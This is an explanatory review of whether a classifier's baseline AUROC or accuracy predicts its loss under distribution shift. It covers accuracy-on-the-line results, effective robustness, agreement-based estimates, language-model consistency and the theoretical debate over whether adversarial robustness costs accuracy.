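# Does a high baseline AUROC predict a small loss under distribution shift?

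## What is compared: AUROC before and after the data change

A binary classifier gives each case a score, with higher scores meaning that the case is more likely to belong to the positive class, such as malignant tumours, true statements or jammed navigation signals. Developers usually test a classifier on data that resemble its training data. When users then apply it to different data, such as patients at another hospital or sentences in another style, its performance often falls. The size of the drop matters to anyone choosing between classifiers, but they often have few labelled cases from the new setting to test on. It would help if performance on the original test data predicted the drop. High performance there might mean that the model has learned patterns that also hold in new settings, that it has fitted the peculiarities of that test set, or neither.

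### Counting pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well scores separate two classes. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a classifier correctly flags against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. More simply, the area is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

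Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three negatives, and the positive at 0.4 outscores all but the one at 0.6. Eight of the nine positive-negative pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a classifier that scores every positive above every negative gets 1.

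Suppose the same classifier then scores six cases from elsewhere, giving the positives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and the negatives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Six of the nine pairs are in order, so the shifted AUROC is 0.67, which is 0.22 below the baseline AUROC of 0.89. Real studies use the same calculation with more pairs. Van Calster and colleagues apply ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. This gives nearly 200,000 pairs, and the AUROC of 0.91 means that the malignant tumour got the higher estimate in about 91% of them.

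AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, although the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extreme risk. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, the match between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies, or take into account the threshold at which a user acts. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats this as a serious defect for real deployments, while Van Calster and colleagues still list AUROC among the essential measures, alongside a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness. After a data change, such as a new scanner that lowered every score by the same amount, decisions at a fixed cut-off could become much worse while AUROC stayed the same. A loss of accuracy is therefore not the same as a loss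 of AUROC, and much of the best-known evidence on changed data concerns accuracy.

AUROC also depends on who is in the test set. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks cases perfectly within each group but gives everyone in one group a higher score than anyone in the other. Its AUROC is 1 on either group alone. On an even mix of the two, with half the cases positive in each, AUROC is 0.75 even though nothing within either group has changed, because positives from the low-scoring group score lower than negatives from the high-scoring one.

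### What can change in the data

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard terms. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and the baseline score comes from ID cases that the model did not train on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ systematically from ID data, and they can do so in many ways.

Most often, the new data come from a different place or a later time. Medical researchers call a test on such data external validation. For chest X-rays, *CHEXSTRAY* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) lists new equipment, software updates, different imaging protocols and changing patient populations as sources of change. It distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. Its example of concept shift is a model that predicts from a radiograph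 whether a COVID patient will die. As treatment improves, the same image indicates a different prognosis. Data from a new site can look very different without a substantial drop in AUROC. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports on a tumour classifier at two new sites. Data from both differed strongly from the original data, but AUROC dropped substantially at only one.

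Synthetic corruption gives the researcher more control, because they can add noise, fog or compression damage to existing test images at a chosen strength and still know the correct labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used to measure progress in computer vision.

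For text, the counterpart is rewording that preserves meaning. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements, added typos and stray punctuation, put them into the inverted word order of "Yoda speak", and translated them into French and Spanish. These changes keep the true or false label the same. The team also negated statements, which flips the label. They trained their classifiers afresh on the altered statements, so "out-of-distribution" here means unlike the language model's training text, not unlike the classifier's training set.

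Adversarial changes differ from other data changes because someone chooses them to cause errors. An attacker searches for a tiny change that makes a particular classifier fail, under a limit such as changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 image models under such attacks. Because the attack adapts to each model, two models tested "under attack" may have been tested on different images.

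### Stating the loss and plotting it

The simplest measure of degradation is baseline AUROC minus shifted AUROC. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) uses it for thirteen detectors of jamming, spoofing and similar faults in satellite navigation. Because the baseline is part of the subtraction, the calculation alone can produce a correlation between the baseline and the difference.

A ratio divides one score by the other, or one loss by another. The corruption benchmark uses a ratio of losses called the relative corruption error. This is the rise in a model's error rate on corrupted images, divided by the rise for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, on the same images. A value of 1 means that both error rates rise by the same amount.

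Calculating a slope requires several changed datasets and a measure of how far each is from the original. Haller and colleagues measure that distance by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to each next piece of a sentence. They fit a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity and use its slope to measure robustness. A slope near zero means the classifier separates true from false about as well on odd wording as on ordinary wording, while a steep negative slope means AUROC falls quickly as perplexity rises.

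These results can be shown in two kinds of scatter plot. The first puts the baseline score on the horizontal axis and the shifted score on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal has lost nothing, and a point's vertical distance below the diagonal is the model's loss. The second also has the baseline on the horizontal axis but puts a measure of robustness, such as the degradation slope, on the vertical axis. Haller and colleagues use the second kind for a single language model, with a point for each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic and professional fields. Sociology and marketing are in the upper right because their AUROC starts high and barely falls. High-school world history also starts high but drops sharply, so it is in the lower right.

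Miller and colleagues plot shifted accuracy against baseline accuracy after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both axes. This is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It sends 0.50 to 0, 0.75 to 0.67, 0.95 to 1.64 and 0.99 to 2.33, so the step from 0.95 to 0.99 takes up about as much room as the step from 0.50 to 0.75. They use it because a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range, and their linear fits are much tighter after the transform. For AUROC, equal steps on the probit axis are also equal changes in the separation between the two classes, if the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. In that case AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.95 then corresponds to a d′ of about 2.33, and one of 0.85 to about 1.47.

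### Staying better and losing less

The question of whether a high baseline AUROC predicts robustness combines two questions. One is whether the model with the higher AUROC before the data change still has the higher AUROC afterward. The other is whether its AUROC falls less. Three invented models show how much the answers can differ.

| Model | Baseline AUROC | Shifted AUROC | Difference | Ratio |
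|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The models rank in the same order after the shift, so choosing A for its baseline AUROC still gives the best model. But A lost five times as much AUROC as C, and its lead over C shrank from 0.20 to 0.12.

More generally, suppose the shifted scores lie on a line, shifted = a + b × baseline. The loss is then (1 − b) × baseline − a. If b is positive, the models keep their order. Models with a higher baseline lose more if b is below 1, as it is for the invented models (about 0.6), and less if b is above 1. Baseline and shifted AUROC can therefore be perfectly correlated whether a higher baseline predicts a larger or a smaller loss.

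Both patterns occur in image classification. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking, and the more accurate models lost less. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the corruption benchmark, reports a different pattern for corrupted images. Networks improved greatly on clean images from AlexNet to ResNet, but relative corruption error suggested that robustness itself had declined.

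The ranking of methods can also change with the data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared all 595 pairs of 35 methods for scoring a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of these comparisons, one method had the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the four. The evidence is mixed on whether the ranking of language models by benchmark score also changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rankings were largely preserved when test questions were paraphrased, even though few models kept their accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work in which changing the prompt format was enough to reorder the models.

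### Two meanings of "trade-off"

"Trade-off" also has two meanings. It can mean that models with higher baselines lose more, or end with lower scores, than models with lower baselines. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) looks for this kind of trade-off by comparing 18 existing ImageNet classifiers under adversarial attack. The term can also mean that a change to how one model is trained makes it more robust but lowers its baseline score.

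Bunzel's figures show why the two need separate names. The robust models were trained on attacked examples, a method called adversarial training. One group consists of 98 models for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On unaltered images, these models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, so the training clearly reduces accuracy. But the ten most robust of the 98 average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, against 87.49% for the whole group. Within the group, then, high robustness goes with high baseline accuracy, probably because better architectures and additional training data raise both. A scatter plot of the 98 models alone would therefore not reveal the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

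Researchers hold three views on how a baseline score relates to performance under distribution shift. Miller and colleagues hold that better models hold up better, since accuracy on the new data is close to a linear function of accuracy on the old across many models and many kinds of shift. Tsipras and colleagues, whose 2019 analysis Bunzel takes as a starting point, argue that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy, and that this trade-off is inherent, however well the model is trained. The third view is that a baseline score alone carries little information about the loss, because models with the same baseline can have very different scores after the shift, depending on what each model relied on and what changed in the data.

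## The view that better models hold up better

The main evidence for this view comes from a test of the opposite suspicion, that the most accurate image classifiers would lose the most accuracy on new images. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning classifiers against the same few test sets, and part of each improvement might have come from fitting those particular images. If so, the newest models' lead over older ones would shrink on new images.

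### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original, and two graduate students replaced the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals, paid online workers to check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000.

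All the models did worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. In percentage points, straight lines described the results well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes, 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet, both exclude 1. On CIFAR-10 the fitted loss is 72.7 − 0.69 × original accuracy, so each extra point of original accuracy goes with a loss about 0.7 points smaller. For a network with an original accuracy of 93.5%, the formula gives a loss of 8.2 points, and the actual loss was 8.3. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while random features, a method older than today's deep networks, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, each extra point of original accuracy goes with a loss only about 0.1 points smaller.

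On both datasets the better models stayed better and also lost less, at least in percentage points. Overfitting to the test set should produce the reverse. Recht and colleagues can't exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. They built two further ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, favouring images that more workers had matched to the intended class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the main new test set, 3.2 points below on the second, and 2.1 points above on the third, which contained the images that workers chose most often. On all three sets, a straight line fitted the relation between the models' original and new accuracy. The baseline score predicted the order of the models each time, but the change in average accuracy depended on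 how the researchers had picked the images.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how such lines could arise, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the classifier be right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

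Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, the accuracies of all classifiers on two test sets then lie on one line, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The line is lower when the images in the second test set are harder, and flatter when their difficulty varies more.

Suppose σ is 1 in both test sets and the average difficulty rises by 0.5. Every classifier then drops by 0.35 on the probit scale. One that started at 95% falls 4.8 points to 90.2%, and one that started at 75% falls 12.4 points to 62.6%. The better classifier loses less even though the same change in difficulty affected both and neither has any special robustness.

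The real ImageNet results look much like this. PNASNet, which had the highest original accuracy, lost 10.7 points. AlexNet lost 12.5, and a pre-neural method called Fisher vectors, which started at 35.1%, lost 11.0. On the probit scale these losses are 0.36, 0.31 and 0.32, so the best model lost slightly more than the other two. On CIFAR-10 the best model and random features each lost about 0.45 on that scale, but the best model's error rate rose 2.8-fold and that of random features 1.9-fold. The choice of scale affects whether better models lose less, but not whether they stay better.

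### Thousands of models

Two careful copies of existing test sets are a mild shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) went further, testing 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. It fitted lines to 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet with no attempt to make them robust. For these models, ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt test set. It explained 95% on both ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and one set of video frames. On a second set of frames, whose categories matched ImageNet's less well, it explained 83%.

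On one of their datasets, ImageNet-A, accuracy plotted against ImageNet accuracy followed a bent line. The dataset's creators included only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified, and this determined where the bend fell. Models less accurate than that network on ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

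Miller and colleagues then asked how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first and tested each model on held-out data from the first and on data from the second. The models differed in architecture, size, training time, amount of training data and random starting point, and ranged from older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on models saved partway through training. The table gives a selection of their results. R² is the share of variation in the new score that a straight line on the probit scale explains.

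| Original data | Change | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet's collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects (YCB-Objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
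| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Most of the scores are accuracies, and none are AUROC. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. The two iWildCam figures come from separate fitted lines because pretrained networks follow a different trend from those trained from scratch. The fit is also looser on iWildCam, partly because some species have ten or fewer test images, which makes the scores noisy.

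The view that better models hold up better draws more support from the variety of the models tested than from any single R². On CIFAR-10 and its second rebuilt test set, Miller and colleagues varied the settings of a simple linear classifier, a random-features model and a deep network. They also stopped training early and cut the training data to as little as 1% of the full set. Each change made the models stronger or weaker but kept them on the same line.

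Where Miller and colleagues found a tight line, the model with the best baseline is also the best or nearly the best on the new data. The slope of the line determines whether that model also loses less. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues fitted lines to many of the same models and found probit slopes between 0.76 and 0.95 on six distribution shifts with tight fits. These slopes are all below 1, so the better models lost more on the probit scale.

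Better models often lose less in percentage points even when they lose more on a probit scale. Baek and colleagues' line for probit-transformed accuracies on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. On that line, a model with 95% accuracy on the original test set falls to 87.9%, a loss of 7.1 points, while one with 85% falls to 74.4%, a loss of 10.6 points. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 for the same test set using untransformed accuracies.

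### Distance from the line

If most models lie on a line, a model's distance from that line is a natural measure of its robustness. Taori and colleagues point out that neither the score on the new data nor the loss in score is a satisfactory measure alone, because both depend on the model's original accuracy.

Their solution is effective robustness, written ρ. It is the model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line gives for a standard model with the same baseline:

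ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the original and new data, and β is the fitted line converted back to ordinary accuracies.

For ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, Baek and colleagues report a probit slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. For a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.842. The fitted line gives 0.946 × 0.842 − 0.309 ≈ 0.487, and Φ(0.487) ≈ 0.687, so a typical model with this baseline should reach 68.7% on the new images. A model that reaches 71% instead has an effective robustness of +2.3 points, even though its accuracy fell by 9 points, and one that reaches 67% has an effective robustness of −1.7 points.

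A model can lie above the line, losing less accuracy than its baseline predicts, and still be less accurate on the new data than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a robustness method changes a given model's accuracy on the new data. They tested models on groups of neighbouring video frames and scored each group by its worst frame. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such dataset. But among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average.

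Very few methods moved models off the line when the new data were ordinary photographs from another source. Resistance to artificial damage carried over poorly. Across non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and resistance to adversarial attacks correlated at −0.05. Much larger training sets sometimes helped. One network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ordinary photographs, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, but another trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. These results strengthen the case for the baseline score, since methods designed to make models robust made so little difference once Taori and colleagues accounted for baseline accuracy.

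CLIP models looked like a large exception because they scored far above the line on several ImageNet variants. They learn to match images with captions from the web, and can then classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) traces much of this advantage to the choice of baseline. The ImageNet test set resembles the training data of an ImageNet model but not that of a CLIP model, so a CLIP model's baseline score is low relative to its general ability.

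Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the baseline was accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC.

Shi and colleagues therefore use both baselines at once. Instead of a line they fit a plane,

logit(new accuracy) = w₁ logit(first baseline) + w₂ logit(second baseline) + b,

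where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) stretches the ends of the scale much as the probit does. Effective robustness is then the distance from the plane, after conversion back to accuracy. For CLIP models trained on another web collection, LAION, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points with the ImageNet baseline to zero with both. For the YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

Adding a second predictor always improves a fit, so the more convincing test uses models left out of the fit. For downloaded LAION models, the second predictor reduced the average error in predicting accuracy on the new data from 22.6 points to 2.6. Some fine-tuned models kept an advantage of several points even with two baselines, but overall CLIP was much less of an exception than it had seemed. The method requires knowing what each model trained on, which developers of large models often keep private. Without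 that information, there may be no test set that clearly qualifies as in-distribution.

### Shifts without a line

The most serious counterexample in Miller and colleagues' experiments is Camelyon17, a dataset of small image patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. The classifier must decide whether a patch contains tumour. The training patches came from three hospitals, and the new data came from a fourth that stains and images tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so the baseline score hardly helped in choosing between them. A straight line fitted to the two accuracies explained only 40% of the variation.

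Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the weak relation. Random variation between training runs didn't fully explain it, because averaging ten runs of each model left R² at 0.39. Pretraining on ImageNet made the relation weaker still, with an R² of 0.05. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals raised accuracy at the new hospital and brought R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. But all these models had high baseline accuracy, so it isn't clear that weaker ones would follow the same line.

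Another possible cause is the small number of slides in the test set. The new hospital's 85,054 patches came from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images. R² was 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with many. Having few slides could therefore explain part of the scatter on Camelyon17, though this experiment doesn't show how much.

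Some artificial changes also weaken the linear relationship. It stays almost perfect under fog, but random noise added independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images gives an R² of 0.44. Noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gives an R² of 0.93, which is consistent with the theory Miller and colleagues derive for normally distributed data.

The line can also fail when the baseline test data contain near copies of training data, which can raise every model's baseline score and hide differences that matter under distribution shift. An early version of iWildCam divided each camera's photographs at random between training and test data. The cameras shoot in bursts, so many test images were near copies of training images. Pretrained networks had similarly high baseline scores, but their scores at new camera locations varied widely. A later version divided the photographs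 by date, and the trend was much clearer.

People who deploy a model usually can't draw these plots, because their new data have no labels. For neural networks, Baek and colleagues got around this by measuring how often two models give an image the same class, which requires no labels. They plotted this agreement on the new data against agreement on the original data, with one point for each pair of models. When accuracies followed a tight line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement also scattered when accuracies did, as on Camelyon17, where R² in their collection of models was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

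This gives a check on whether to trust the baseline ranking, and an estimate of the loss itself. In its simplest form the method has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the original and the new data.
2. Fit a line to these agreements on the probit scale.
3. Apply that line to each model's baseline accuracy.

For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 90% baseline accuracy should therefore reach 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%, so the estimate is within one percentage point.

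A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreements with the others, had an average error of 1.1 points on this test set and 2.1 on the rebuilt ImageNet. On a second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the two lines had different slopes (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement), and the average error rose to 3.9 points. A tight agreement line is good evidence that the ranking will hold, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the loss. On Camelyon17 the error was 5.5 points. Someone with a single model can use copies saved during its training, though the estimate will be less precise. For older methods such as random forests, the two lines don't match, even when the models' accuracies lie on the line.

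### Consistency in language models

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view for language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that a model that has mastered a task will answer its questions the same way however a user presents them. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Every question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two or four worked examples in the prompt, three noise conditions (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings around the text) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

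A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers were the same, whether right or wrong. Across all model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, with a fitted slope of 1.05. Much of this fit reflects differences between tasks more than between models, because the datasets differ greatly in difficulty.

One objection is that accurate models have to be consistent, since all correct answers to the same question are the same. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues respond by comparing the models with a random baseline, in which each of the 24 answers is right independently with a probability equal to the model's accuracy. Under this baseline, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 right only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴), and a model with 80% accuracy less than 1% of the time. On IMDB, where the models had accuracies of 95% to 97%, the baseline consistencies were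 between 33% and 54%, and the actual consistencies were between 81% and 94%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the models exceeded the random baseline by 62.9 points on average.

This answers one version of the objection, but independent answers are an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a model always answers some questions correctly and answers the rest at random. Its consistency is roughly the share of questions it always gets right. Consistency would then rise almost in step with accuracy, even though the model is stable only on those questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues might accept this account, since they argue that competence at a task produces consistency. But the account would give no reason to expect the same accuracy on harder questions or in an unfamiliar field. Their tests covered only light changes that preserve meaning, and they leave adversarial attacks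 to later work.

The experiment doesn't directly test whether better models stay better or whether they lose less, because none of the 24 configurations is the original from which a loss could be measured. It comes closer to testing whether they lose less, since a model whose answers never change can't lose accuracy. But a model can also be consistent because it fails every version of a question. In an existing benchmark of questions about tables, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analyse, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models on financial questions, at 4%, and the highest robustness score, at 0.63, which measures how little a model's results vary between versions of a question.

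Models of similar accuracy can also differ a good deal in consistency. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

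## The view that robustness costs accuracy

Training an image classifier to resist adversarial attacks usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Some researchers had expected this training to raise accuracy, since it adds difficult examples and more examples normally improve a classifier. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that on some problems this loss is unavoidable, because the features that give the highest accuracy are also the easiest for an attacker to reverse. On such a problem, baseline accuracy close to 100% would suggest that the classifier is vulnerable to attack.

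### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each case has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it will favour the weak features.

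An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, cannot flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of the weak features' average then falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. Its AUROC falls from almost 1 to almost 0, because its separation d′ goes from 6 to −6. The strong feature alone has an AUROC of 0.95 before and after the attack.

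The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then accuracy under this attack is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ,

which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

The reason is that the input does not show whether it has been attacked, so a classifier has to treat disagreements between the strong feature and the weak average the same way in both situations. In ordinary data the two disagree about 5% of the time, nearly always because the strong feature is wrong. Under attack they disagree about 95% of the time, and then the strong feature is right. A classifier with an ordinary error of at most δ can follow the strong feature in at most δ/0.05 of the disagreements, so under attack it is right in at most 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ of all cases.

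| Standard accuracy at least | Accuracy under attack at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution. The bound does not show that real images resemble this problem. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave them none. When they trained standard classifiers on more of these pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

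### Room between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in real image sets are too far apart for the argument to apply. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. The margin was smallest in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the attack was the same and the distance was 0.094, excluding three duplicate or very noisy images.

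If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is right on every image and on every copy altered by less than r. It computes

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r

and labels x positive when f is above 0. A positive image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so f is at least 1. Altering the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and therefore changes f by less than 1. The label can't flip. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the size of the attack.

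The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are not separated in this sense, because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to, because in high dimensions, cases in a finite sample are far apart whether or not the classes overlap. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test, even though the trade-off provably holds there. With 10,000 weak features, any two of 60,000 cases would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the attack's size of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns all the images a class could contain, whereas they measured only the images in the datasets.

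The existence of such a classifier also doesn't mean that anyone can train it. The one in the proof requires the distance to every possible member of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues more generally that training on data may not produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even though human vision shows that such classifiers exist and networks trained on data become accurate.

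In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 83.5%, against 93.8% for the standard network. They blame poor generalisation for the lower accuracy. To support this, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output changes under attack. On SVHN, this raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. Because both scores rose, the original network was not at an unavoidable limit. On MNIST, adversarial training raised a small network's accuracy under attack from 59.8% to 97.2% and left its accuracy on unaltered images at about 99.3%.

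### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer a different explanation. They consider a case where a perfect classifier exists and the training method could represent it, but there is too little data to identify it. They show that adding even correctly labelled examples can then make predictions worse.

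Their smallest example is a linear rule with three weights. The true weights are 1, 0 and some third value, and the only training case is (0, 0, 1). This case determines the third weight but not the other two. The fitting method chooses the smallest weights that match the data, so it sets both to 0. Adding the case (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer of 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now off by 0.5.

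Whether this helps depends on the population. If the first two inputs each have a mean square of 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second input instead has a mean square of 10, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. Enough data would determine all three weights and remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less as they added labelled images.

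Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST, and it lowered accuracy only with more images. The two findings may fit different parts of one curve of the accuracy gap against the amount of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and others (2020) that, under a weak attack, this gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. Under an attack strong enough to change the true label, the gap never disappears.

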